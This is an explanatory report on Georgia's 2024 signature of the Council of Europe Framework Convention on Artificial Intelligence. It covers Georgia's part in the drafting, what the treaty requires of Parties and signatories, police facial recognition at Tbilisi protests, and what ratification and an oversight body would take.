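# Georgia's signature of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

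## How did Georgia come to sign the treaty?

Georgia's justice minister, Rati Bregadze, signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (treaty no. 225, "the Framework Convention") at a conference in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its full title adds the words "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". The treaty is the first legally binding international agreement on AI and human rights, and Georgia was one of its first ten signatories. As of 23 October 2026, Georgia had not ratified the treaty and so was not bound by it.

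The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. Georgia has been a member since 1999. The Council is separate from the European Union, to which Georgia does not belong, but even the press confuses the two. At the signing, the Council's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said that the rise of AI must uphold "our standards", meaning the Council's. The Georgian news site Civil.ge misquoted this as "EU standards" in *Georgia Signed CoE Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights*.

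A state or organisation usually joins a treaty of this kind in two steps. It first signs the treaty, which makes it a Signatory. A Signatory is not yet bound by the treaty's provisions and owes only a narrow duty of good faith in the meantime. It then consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, after any approval its own law requires, and becomes a Party once the treaty is in force for it.

According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them Council member states, before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. In Georgian coverage, Civil.ge wrote that the treaty would enter into force three months after ratification, as if Georgia's ratification alone were enough. *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Georgian NGO IDFI,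 describes the treaty as binding once each signatory ratifies it at home and omits the threshold of five.

A framework convention sets out general principles and obligations and leaves much of the detail to the Parties. This one covers areas such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy across the life cycle of AI systems. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI, which may partly explain why justice ministers rather than economy ministers gathered for the signing.

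### Five years of drafting

Preparatory work began in 2019 in a temporary body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), set up to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) explains that all the Council's member states were members of the committee; there were 47 of them until Russia's expulsion in March 2022. Georgia was therefore a member automatically, and its membership does not show that its government did any of the work. The committee also included 6 observer states, 26 internet companies, 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations, and several dozen other bodies.

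CAHAI finished its work in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework. Its successor, the intergovernmental Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), first met in April 2022 and wrote the treaty. The Committee of Ministers is the Council's decision-making body, and every member state has a seat on it. On 30 June 2022, it told the CAI to proceed quickly with a legally binding instrument, according to EU Monitor, a website that follows EU legislation.

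Georgia had the same formal weight in the CAI as any other member state. Each member state had one vote, while the European Union, the observer states and the civil society organisations could attend but not vote, according to *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, an account of the negotiations by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch. In practice, much depended on who drafted the text. The committee's chair, with help from the Council's secretariat, prepared the revised Zero Draft, from which the governments worked, and the committee made it public in February 2023.

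Delegates then went through the text three times. A consolidated draft came out in July 2023, after the first reading. The committee released the results of the second reading in December 2023 and completed the third at its March 2024 meeting. The draft then went to other Council bodies. On 16 April the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of the national parliaments, welcomed it but complained that it did not cover private actors as fully as public ones. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and, as EU Monitor notes, agreed to open it for signature in Vilnius that September.

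### Georgia's seat on the committee

The CAI's secretariat listed the participants at each of the ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. These lists are the best evidence of what Georgia did during the drafting. Georgia had someone present at eight of the meetings, and three people took part on its behalf in total.

Dimitri Gugunava was the only Georgian delegate on the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2022) for the opening meeting in Rome. He was manager for digital governance and cyber security at the Digital Governance Agency, a public body. He was again the only Georgian on the Council of Europe's list for September 2022. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for the January meeting also includes Nikoloz Popiashvili, legal adviser to the president of the Personal Data Protection Service, which was Georgia's data protection authority at the time.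 Both men were on the list for February as well. All four meetings were hybrid, so the listed delegates may not have travelled to them.

The data protection authority then stopped taking part. According to the Council of Europe's lists, Georgia's only delegate at the April 2023 meeting was Teona Akhvlediani, a lawyer at the Digital Governance Agency, and Gugunava returned to join her at the next meeting, from 31 May to 2 June. No Georgian data protection official is listed after that, although privacy and personal data protection became one of the treaty's principles.

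The Council of Europe's lists for the October and December 2023 plenaries show "No representative" for Georgia. These absences matter mainly because the second reading fell between the July draft and the December meeting, and the only plenaries in that period were the two that Georgia missed. Its absence was not unusual, however. Five other member states sent nobody in October and ten others sent nobody in December; Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iceland, Montenegro and North Macedonia missed both. Georgia could still have commented in writing.

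Gugunava came back for the final reading. He was the only member of the delegation and appears as "Head of Delegation" on the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for January and on its list for the last drafting meeting, from 11 to 14 March.

The table compares Georgia's attendance with that of its two South Caucasus neighbours and Moldova, which later signed on the same day as Georgia. The figures are the number of names on each list.

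| CAI plenary | Georgia's delegates | Georgia | Armenia | Azerbaijan | Moldova |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, April 2022 | Gugunava | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd, September 2022 | Gugunava | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3rd, January 2023 | Gugunava, Popiashvili | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4th, February 2023 | Gugunava, Popiashvili | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 5th, April 2023 | Akhvlediani | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6th, May–June 2023 | Gugunava, Akhvlediani | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
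| 7th, October 2023 | none | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8th, December 2023 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 9th, January 2024 | Gugunava | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10th, March 2024 | Gugunava | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total entries | | 11 | 23 | 19 | 17 |

Georgia has the fewest entries of the four countries, and Azerbaijan and Moldova never missed a meeting. Armenia sent a deputy minister to each of the first four plenaries, whereas Georgia's delegates were always officials and lawyers from its agencies.

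A delegation of one looks ordinary, though, when compared with the rest of the committee. Twelve member states, including Hungary, Portugal and Sweden, had a single representative at the final meeting in March 2024, and three had none. Among the larger delegations, Switzerland had nine representatives, the United Kingdom 14 and Türkiye 27. One well-prepared delegate can do a good deal in a committee where every state has one vote, so the size of a delegation is a poor guide to how seriously a government took the negotiations.

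The lists record names and posts but not who said what, so they do not show whether Georgia shaped the text. Georgia held none of the committee's offices at the outset. In Rome the chair was a Swiss ambassador, Thomas Schneider, and the vice-chair came from Slovenia. The delegates marked as members of the Bureau, the small group that helps to run the committee, came from Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

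Digital Watch follows the treaty from draft to draft and mentions no Georgian proposal or comment. This is limited evidence that Georgia made none, because Digital Watch doesn't credit other governments with particular amendments either and traces the successive drafts to the chair and the secretariat. Observers sometimes noted who was active. For example, the International Chamber of Commerce wrote in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its report on the January 2023 plenary, that representatives of the European Commission "contributed actively to the negotiations". The record gives only a name and a job title for each of the two Georgians at that meeting, which documents Georgia's attendance but not its influence.

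### The ceremony in Vilnius

Georgia signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day the Council of Europe opened it for signature at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. The Council's 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other states had negotiated the text. Six other Council members signed that day (Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom), as did Israel, the United States and the European Union. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's Secretary General, called the treaty "a strong and balanced text" and hoped that ratifications would follow quickly.

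No EU member state signed separately. All 27 belong to the Council of Europe, so the seven Council members that signed were among the 19 outside the EU. Georgia signed early, but early signature was fairly common in that group. It was the only one of the three South Caucasus states to sign that day, although Armenia and Azerbaijan had each sent more people to the drafting.

Involvement in the committee was a poor predictor of which states signed first. Iceland did, though it had no representative at any of the ten plenaries. Switzerland, whose ambassador had chaired the drafting, and Türkiye, which had 27 delegates, did not sign in Vilnius. Georgia's modest attendance therefore neither explains its signature nor casts doubt on it. To find the reasons, one has to look at what the government said.

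According to Agenda.ge's *Georgian Justice Minister signs CoE convention on AI* (2024), a news report based on the Justice Ministry's account, Bregadze stressed that the convention was the "first" binding international document aimed at balancing the use of AI with the protection of human rights. He said his ministry's two priorities were to bring modern technologies into the justice system and public services, and to create legal rules so that the use of technology and AI would comply fully with human rights standards. The public broadcaster's report, 1TV's *Georgian Justice Minister signs CoE AI Convention* (2024), gives a similar account of his remarks.

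Almost any signatory could have given these reasons. They present the treaty as a complement to the ministry's own plans for digital services. Bregadze does not, in either report, name a Georgian law that would have to change or a date by which parliament might ratify the treaty.

Bregadze made one concrete promise, which 1TV quotes as "The Ministry of Justice will establish the AI Centre for Law." Agenda.ge reports that the ministry was to launch a Legal Center of Artificial Intelligence "in the near future", presumably the same institution. Neither outlet gives its tasks, budget or opening date, so it is hard to tell whether Bregadze meant a research unit, a body to draft AI legislation or something closer to a supervisor. The announcement did not commit Georgia to anything under the treaty, and setting up the centre would not bring the country closer to becoming a Party.

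Bregadze signed at a tense time in Georgian politics. In May 2024 the ruling party, Georgian Dream, had pushed through a law on "foreign influence" despite strong objections from European institutions, and a parliamentary election was due on 26 October, seven weeks after the ceremony.

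## What does the treaty require, and what does a signature alone require?

As a Party, Georgia would have to keep its public bodies' use of AI consistent with human rights, manage the risks of AI systems, give affected people a way to complain, set up independent oversight and report on its progress. As a Signatory, it must only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not become a Party.

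The treaty assigns its duties to "each Party" or "the Parties" (Council of Europe, 2024). It mentions signatories only in the preamble and in the final clauses, which deal with matters such as entry into force and notifications. The Council of Europe's explanatory report is the best guide to what the drafters meant, although it is not an authoritative interpretation.

### What the treaty covers

The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3 covers activities at every stage of such a system's life, from design to retirement, if they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

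A Party must apply the treaty directly to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The drafters understood "public authority" to mean any public-law body at any level, from a ministry to a municipality. They also meant the rule to cover contractors and public procurement, so a ministry could not avoid the treaty by hiring a company to run its AI system.

For other private actors, a Party must either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks they create. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change its declaration later. If a Georgian bank used AI to decide who gets a loan, for example, Georgia could apply the treaty's rules to the bank or rely on measures of its own, such as consumer protection rules. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, those measures can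 be administrative or even voluntary, and they don't always require new legislation.

Article 3 also contains three exemptions. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A Party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law and respect the Party's democratic institutions.

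The national security exemption matters most for the police. According to the explanatory report, the treaty covers regular law enforcement, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. The treaty does not define those interests, which gives a government some room to describe ordinary policing as a security matter. Even then, the government's human rights obligations under other treaties would still apply.

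A state that joins the treaty cannot opt out of parts of it. Article 34 allows only one reservation, which is for federal states.

### The duties of a Party

Most of the duties require a Party to "adopt or maintain" measures to achieve some result. The word "maintain" means that a Party whose existing laws already achieve the result need not pass new ones. The measures should be proportionate to the risk, so a Party can set stricter rules for a system that helps judges decide cases than for one that sorts a ministry's post.

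Article 4 requires each Party to have measures that ensure AI activities are consistent with its existing human rights obligations. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights. In practice, a Party would have to check whether its existing laws and institutions still protect people when a public body starts using AI.

Article 5, on democracy, requires a Party to take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice. The Party must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The explanatory report mentions illegal or arbitrary surveillance as one danger, because it can restrict freedom of assembly and expression.

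Article 6 requires each Party to implement the principles in Articles 7 to 13 in a way that suits its legal system.

| Article | Principle | What a Party must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Dignity and autonomy | Take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Have adequate requirements in place, including for identifying AI-generated content |
| 9 | Accountability | Ensure that someone is answerable for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
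| 10 | Equality | Ensure respect for equality and the ban on discrimination, and work to overcome inequalities |
| 11 | Privacy | Protect privacy and personal data, with effective safeguards for individuals |
| 12 | Reliability | Promote reliable systems, for example through quality and security requirements |
| 13 | Safe innovation | Enable supervised test environments, as appropriate |

Some of these principles are more binding than others. Article 11 requires a Party to ensure that its measures protect personal data, while Article 13 only calls on it to enable test environments.

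Article 14, on remedies, is more specific. A Party must ensure that public bodies and others document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that authorised bodies can obtain this information. Where appropriate, the people affected should get it too. They need enough information to contest a decision that a system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain to the authorities.

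Article 15 adds procedural safeguards for systems that significantly affect human rights. The convention's Explanatory Report gives human review, before or after a decision, as an example. A Party must also seek to ensure that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human. A chatbot on a government website would probably need such a notice. The requirement is not meant to apply where a notice would defeat the purpose of using the system, for example in law enforcement.

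According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, each Party decides whether a system has a "significant" effect and what "substantially informed" means, as long as its decisions are consistent with human rights law.

Article 16 requires each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems. These measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and take account of the views of people whose rights are at stake. The treaty itself does not ban any use of AI, but each Party must consider whether a moratorium or ban is needed for uses it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

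Several shorter articles require a Party to implement the treaty without discrimination, take account of the needs of children and people with disabilities, seek public discussion of important questions about AI, and promote digital skills.

The last two duties concern supervision. Article 24 requires each Party to report on what it has done within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, to the Conference of the Parties, a body made up of the Parties' representatives. Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one domestic oversight mechanism that is independent and impartial and has the powers, expertise and resources to do its job. An existing institution can do this. The drafters also accept oversight from within a government body, if it has enough distance from the officials it supervises.

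### What the signature requires

Georgia's present obligation comes from a different treaty, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties. Under its Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty (quoted in Kritsiotis, *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*). The duty lasts until the state has made clear that it does not intend to become a party.

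This narrow duty requires a state to avoid certain acts, but not to pass a law, create an institution or write a report. An act must also be much more serious to "defeat" a treaty's purpose than to "breach" the treaty. If two states signed a treaty for the return of a painting, for example, the state holding it would defeat the treaty's purpose by burning it, but not merely by keeping it on display until ratification.

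It is hard to think of something a state could do before ratifying the Framework Convention that would make it impossible to comply afterwards. Most of the treaty's duties concern how a state regulates AI over time, and a government that regulates badly today can usually still change course after it ratifies. But the treaty's aim is very broad. Article 1 seeks to make AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", and the preamble opposes the use of AI for repression that violates international human rights law. This gives some force to the argument that, in an extreme case, a Signatory that built a large system of AI repression would be defeating the treaty's purpose. If the argument applied to every abusive use of AI, however, signing would have nearly the same effect as ratifying, and there would be little reason to have two separate steps.

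Georgia could end the duty at any time by making clear that it does not intend to become a Party. Article 18 prescribes no particular form for this, but slowness in ratifying is not enough by itself. By contrast, a Party that wanted to leave the Framework Convention would have to formally notify the Council of Europe's Secretary General, and its withdrawal would take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

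The Convention's duties to report and to have an oversight body apply only to Parties. Georgia has signed but is not a Party, so its two-year period for submitting a first report has not begun. In its explainer of 30 September 2024, IDFI wrongly applied both duties to signatories, writing that countries must report "within two years of signing the Convention" and that each signatory must establish an independent supervisory mechanism. Under that reading, Georgia's first report would have been due by 5 September 2026.

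IDFI made a related mistake when it described the Conference of the Parties as already established and composed of representatives of the signatory countries. Only Parties are represented there, and there can be no Parties until the treaty enters into force. IDFI treats the provisions as binding only after ratification, so it seems to have used "signatory" loosely rather than to have taken a different view of the law.

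Signatories may still end up sharing some information. The explanatory report encourages the Parties to invite signatories to describe the steps they have taken on AI risks, though Georgia would be free to decline.

### An example: facial recognition at protests

Georgian police appear to use facial recognition to identify protesters, whom courts then fine. This practice illustrates what does and doesn't change when a Signatory becomes a Party.

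Daily protests began outside the parliament in Tbilisi in November 2024. The next month, parliament raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari. The new fine is about twice the average monthly income, according to Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2025).

IDFI's *Massive Surveillance of Protesters and Inadequate Response* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how the police identify people. IDFI counted more than 40 cameras around the parliament building. It studied about 20 hours of recordings from two of them and concluded that operators were steering the cameras by hand and zooming in on faces, including those of people standing on the pavement. The police then obtained the recordings from the state's emergency centre, 112, and uploaded them to what the case files call a "special electronic program". The files do not mention facial recognition, but IDFI infers that the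 program used it because it sees no other way the program could have identified people.

Procurement records support this inference. AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced* traces the interior ministry's purchases of Polyface, a facial recognition system from the Moscow company Papillon, back to 2013. The system compares faces with photographs from the civil registry. Nika Simonishvili, a defence lawyer, told AlgorithmWatch that a prosecutor had said "We use Artificial Intelligence" in court before a colleague told her to stop. Human Rights Watch more cautiously refers to the "reported use" of the technology. There is good evidence for the practice in general, but evidence that the police used the software in a particular case is often indirect.

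AlgorithmWatch interviewed a lecturer it calls Nino. In March 2025 a court summoned her over a road-blocking incident two and a half months earlier, showed her surveillance footage of herself and fined her 5,000 lari. She never received the ticket, and five months later she found her bank accounts frozen. Penalties have since become harsher. According to the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association's *Briefing Note on Freedom of Assembly in Georgia* (2026), detention has been the only penalty for certain protest offences since October 2025.

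While Georgia is only a signatory, Nino cannot rely on the Framework Convention. It does not oblige Georgia to tell her how the software identified her, to assess the system's risks or to report on its use. The Vienna Convention probably doesn't help her either, because the government could still switch the system off and comply fully after ratification. Her best argument would be that this kind of surveillance is contrary to the Framework Convention's preamble, but that would read a narrow duty very broadly.

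The police are still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, to which Georgia is already a party and which protects private life and peaceful assembly. The Social Justice Center, a Georgian human rights organisation, explains that in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights found that using facial recognition to identify, locate and arrest a peaceful protester over an administrative offence violated the right to respect for private life. The judgment was against Russia, but a Georgian protester could invoke the same reasoning.

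Georgian law also limits the use of biometric data, though NGOs there disagree about how. IDFI argues that the data protection law does not allow the police to use such data for administrative offences. The Social Justice Center thinks a February 2025 amendment created a formal legal basis, but that using facial recognition to impose fines is still disproportionate. Democracy Research Institute's *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026) says the authority for the practice comes from ministerial orders, which the institute considers too vague to meet European standards.

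If Georgia had ratified the treaty and it were in force, Article 3 would directly cover the interior ministry's use of the software, because the ministry is a public authority. The government might reply that the protests threatened national security, but it would have difficulty showing that a fine for standing in the road protected it. The drafters also expressly kept ordinary policing within the treaty. Their comment on policing refers to "crimes", whereas Georgian law classes standing in the road as an administrative offence. This should make no difference, because the comment only explains the limits of the security exemption, and Article 3 covers public authorities whatever kind of offence they are pursuing.

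Articles 4 and 11 would then require Georgia to bring the practice into line with its existing obligations on human rights and privacy, including those the Court applied in *Glukhin*. Article 5 would require measures to protect people's participation in public debate. Several protesters told AlgorithmWatch that they had stopped attending protests, or had stopped chanting and carrying posters, for fear of the cameras.

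Article 14 of the treaty would probably make the most practical difference. If an identification is the main evidence for a fine, it has surely "substantially informed" the decision, so Nino would need enough information to contest it. A file that refers only to a "special electronic program" would hardly provide that. The government could invoke public order to withhold some details, but it would have to justify doing so under human rights law.

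She would also need an effective way to complain. IDFI helped eight people complain to the Personal Data Protection Service in early 2025. The service declined to examine the complaints because the complainants were facing court proceedings. It opened two inspections of its own into the use of biometric data, but a year later the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association knew of no final decision. The authorities have since abolished the service, which would raise a separate problem under Article 26.

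Other articles would add less. Under Article 15, Georgia would have to provide effective safeguards, such as having a person check each match, but would not have to warn protesters that the cameras used AI. Article 16 would require Georgia to assess the system's risks and consider a ban. The human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe has advised states not to use facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters, as the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association notes. Georgia could consider that advice and still decide against a ban, although *Glukhin* would make the decision hard to defend.

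### Are the duties too weak?

SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* calls the treaty's intent laudable but objects to the exclusions and exemptions needed to satisfy so many countries. The duties are also often softly worded. Parties must "seek to ensure" some results and take other steps only "as appropriate", and they decide for themselves when several safeguards apply.

Enforcement is weaker still. The Conference of the Parties has no fixed timetable, and its recommendations are not legally binding. Parties that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty creates no court, no penalties and no international body to which individuals can complain. If Georgia ratified the treaty and then ignored Nino's complaint, she could not take her case to the Conference.

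The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that states with very different legal systems need flexibility. It describes the duty to protect human rights as one of result, meaning that a Party can choose its own methods provided that the result conforms with its obligations. The preamble adds that further instruments may supplement the treaty on specific issues.

This is a reasonable defence of the general wording, since a detailed rule on facial recognition might not suit every country's police and courts and could soon be out of date. It is a less convincing defence of the weak enforcement, because a duty of result depends on a body that properly checks the result. The treaty leaves most of the checking to institutions within each country, and Georgia's data protection service refused to examine the complaints that mattered most here. For someone in Nino's position, the European Court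 of Human Rights would remain the stronger protection, and Georgia is subject to its jurisdiction whether or not it ratifies the treaty. Ratification would mainly add duties that apply before a case reaches a court, such as assessing a system's risks, documenting its use and explaining its role to the people it affects.

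## Has Georgia ratified, and what would ratification take?

Georgia had not ratified the Framework Convention as of 26 November 2026, more than two years after Bregadze signed it.

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories in its table *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Georgia's row showed only the date of its signature, with no ratification. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office publishes monthly lists of later changes. The October list in the Council's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) adds one event for this treaty, a ratification by Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October. The November list, as of 26 November, adds none. The Treaty Office's front page showed nothing newer on 2 December, but it isn't a complete record.

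Georgia appears in the October list for a different treaty, a new protocol on money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It signed that protocol on 14 October, along with eight other signatories. Its government was therefore still signing Council of Europe treaties while it left the AI convention unratified.

These records show only what a state has completed in Strasbourg. A ratification bill waiting in the Georgian parliament would not appear in them.

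### Twenty-one signatures, two ratifications

| Signed | Council of Europe members | Others | Ratified since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | European Union, Israel, United States | European Union, 15 May 2026 |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | | |
| 11 February 2025 | | Canada, Japan | |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | | |
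| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | | |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | | |
| 2 September 2025 | | Uruguay | |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | | 28 October 2026 |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | | |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | | |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | | |

Georgia is one of 19 signatories that have not ratified. Of the ten that signed in Vilnius, only the European Union has ratified. Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, like Georgia, have not. The delay alone is weak evidence of Georgia's attitude to the treaty.

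The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing it, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had to consent first, and did so on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The EU's ratification has no legal effect on Georgia, which is not an EU member.

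Bosnia and Herzegovina is a more useful comparison because it is a small state outside the EU that, like Georgia, missed the CAI's October and December 2023 plenaries. It ratified less than 11 months after signing. According to *Council of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session* (2025), a government press release, ministers told the human rights ministry to sign the treaty and then send the foreign ministry the documents needed to start ratification. Bregadze's reported remarks in Vilnius included no such instruction. Bosnia's case suggests that a willing government can ratify fairly quickly, though it doesn't show how much the country will have to change to comply.

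Some websites wrongly say that the treaty is already in force. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) says that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty, and gives its date of entry into force as 1 November 2025. On that date the treaty had 17 signatories and no ratifications. France had still not signed it by late October 2026.

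### Why Georgia's ratification would not be enough

Under Article 30, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU counts as one ratification towards the five, rather than one for each of its 27 members, and does not count towards the three. Bosnia and Herzegovina counts towards both.

The treaty therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. If Georgia ratified, the total would rise to three, including two member states, and the treaty would still need two more, at least one from a member state. Fourteen member states, including Georgia, have signed without ratifying, so there are enough candidates. EU member states could also ratify, but they would have to sign first.

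The treaty cannot enter into force until three months after the fifth ratification. The earliest possible date is 1 April 2027, which would require three suitable signatories to ratify before the end of December 2026.

If Georgia were among the first five to ratify, it would become a Party on the day the treaty took effect and would owe its first report within two years. If it ratified later, a three-month wait would run from the day it deposited its ratification with the Council's Secretary General. If Georgia ratified before the treaty took effect, it would still have the narrow duty it already has as a signatory under the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's purpose, as long as entry into force was not unduly delayed.

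Joining early still has an advantage. The Conference of the Parties must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and it will decide the format of the Parties' reports. A state that is already a Party can help write those rules and block proposals it dislikes. The Parties must also agree unanimously before the Council can invite any state that took no part in the drafting. A government that doubts the value of outside monitoring might find these powers attractive, but it would have to accept the treaty's duties to get them.

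### From the government to parliament

Ratification in Georgia requires a vote in parliament, normally after the government submits the treaty. The constitution requires a majority of all 150 members, not just those present, so ratification needs 76 votes. Georgian Dream won 89 seats in the October 2024 election and could ratify the treaty without opposition votes.

After the parliamentary vote, Georgia would still have to deposit its instrument of ratification, the document that formally states its consent, with the Secretary General. Until then, the other signatories could not treat Georgia as having ratified.

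Georgia is not a federation, so it could not use the treaty's one permitted reservation. Its main choices would be how to deal with private companies and whether to limit where in its territory the treaty applies.

### What Georgia would have to declare

Georgia made no declaration on private actors when it signed, so it would have to make one when it ratified. Three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database show the options.

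Norway promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to private actors. If Georgia did the same, an employer that used AI to reject job applicants would come under the same principles as a ministry. Georgia would need to check that its laws dealt with the risks of such systems before anyone was harmed, and gave rejected applicants enough information and a way to complain.

The EU also promised in its declaration to apply the principles and obligations to private actors, but through the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It added that other EU rules may contribute. Georgia could not copy this text, because the AI Act is not part of Georgian law. It would have to name Georgian legislation with a similar effect, or pass some.

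Ukraine chose the treaty's other option and said it would take "other appropriate measures", but named none. This would be the easiest model for Georgia, since parliament could ratify without first deciding on detailed rules for companies. But Georgians would learn very little from it about what protection they could expect from a bank or an employer. Georgia could begin with Ukraine's approach and move to Norway's once it had suitable laws. Georgia's existing human rights obligations would still apply under either approach.

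A territorial declaration is optional, but Georgia would have good reason to make one. Its government does not control Abkhazia or South Ossetia, which are internationally recognised as part of Georgia, and Russia keeps troops in both. Under general treaty law, a treaty binds a state for its entire territory unless a different intention is clear. Without a declaration, Georgia could take on duties to supervise AI in places its inspectors cannot enter.

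Ukraine faced the same problem. When it signed, it declared that the treaty would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Russia's aggression had completely ended and Ukraine's territorial integrity, full control of its border and constitutional order had been restored. The Dutch database records no objection to this declaration. Georgia could adapt the wording, which limits the treaty's reach without giving up any claim to the land.

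Alternatively, Georgia could list the territory to which the treaty applies and extend it later. Article 32 allows this, with a wait of about three months before each extension takes effect. The EU's declaration is closer to this approach, since it refers to the territories where the EU's treaties apply. Norway made no territorial declaration. Ukraine's model seems better suited to Georgia because it makes the exclusion temporary from the start.

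### Is the State Audit Office a suitable watchdog?

Ratification would also require Georgia to have an independent body to oversee compliance. The Personal Data Protection Service was an obvious candidate until parliament abolished it.

On 17 December 2025 parliament amended the data protection law and related acts to dissolve the service on 2 March 2026 and move its functions and powers to the State Audit Office. The same package dissolved the Anti-Corruption Bureau and gave its work to the State Audit Office too, according to a brief by the law firm BGI Legal, published by AmCham Georgia. Also on 17 December, parliament abolished the office of the Business Ombudsman and passed its functions to the economy ministry.

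The transfer may still meet the treaty's standard. The State Audit Office has a stronger legal position than the service had, because Georgia's constitution guarantees the Office's independence, whereas parliament had created the service by ordinary law and could abolish it the same way. The amendments also replaced the service's name with the Office's throughout Georgian legislation, so the service's powers should have passed to the Office, at least in law.

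It is less clear that the Office has the expertise and resources that Article 26 also requires. It has traditionally checked how public bodies spend money. To supervise facial recognition, it would need people who could test how often the software misidentifies someone and judge whether the police had a legal basis for using it. It would also have to supervise private companies that handle personal data. BGI Legal's summary mentions the transfer of functions and powers but not of staff or budgets, and the Office took on anti-corruption work at the same time.

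A watchdog's independence also depends on whether it can expect to survive annoying the government. Parliament had already abolished the service's predecessor, the State Inspector's Service, effective March 2022, so Georgia has closed its data protection authority twice in four years. Officials in a third institution, even one with constitutional protection, would find it hard to ignore that history.

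Georgia's loss in March 2026 was limited, because the service had done little for the protesters who complained to it. The State Audit Office could still show that it was a better supervisor by finishing the service's two inspections into biometric data and publishing the results. Its constitutional status would do little to improve supervision if it left the inspections unresolved.

Georgia could choose another body or share the task among several. The Public Defender, the country's human rights ombudsman, has more experience with rights complaints, but mostly issues recommendations and cannot order the police to switch off a system. Article 26 calls for oversight bodies to cooperate where practicable, so the Public Defender could handle human rights issues while the State Audit Office used its inspection powers. This would probably be stronger than relying on the State Audit Office alone.

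### Would Georgia need an AI law first?

The treaty does not require a Party to have a special AI law or a national AI strategy. Article 1 allows general measures "that apply irrespective of the type of technology used". Georgia could rely partly on its data protection, discrimination and administrative decision rules, if they gave people the protection the treaty requires.

However, general laws may leave gaps. A data protection law can restrict the use of someone's photograph, but the treaty's risk rules also cover systems that harm people without using their personal data. Georgia would need a way to require public bodies to document and monitor such systems and, where appropriate, test them before use. Parliament could do this by passing a short law or amending existing ones. A strategy alone would not be enough, because it would not give anyone a right to an explanation or a right to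 complain.

The Legal Center of Artificial Intelligence that Bregadze promised in Vilnius could help draft legislation. But it would be a poor main oversight body if it sat inside the Justice Ministry, because the ministry wants to introduce more technology into the courts and public services. The center would need to be clearly separate from the officials running those projects.

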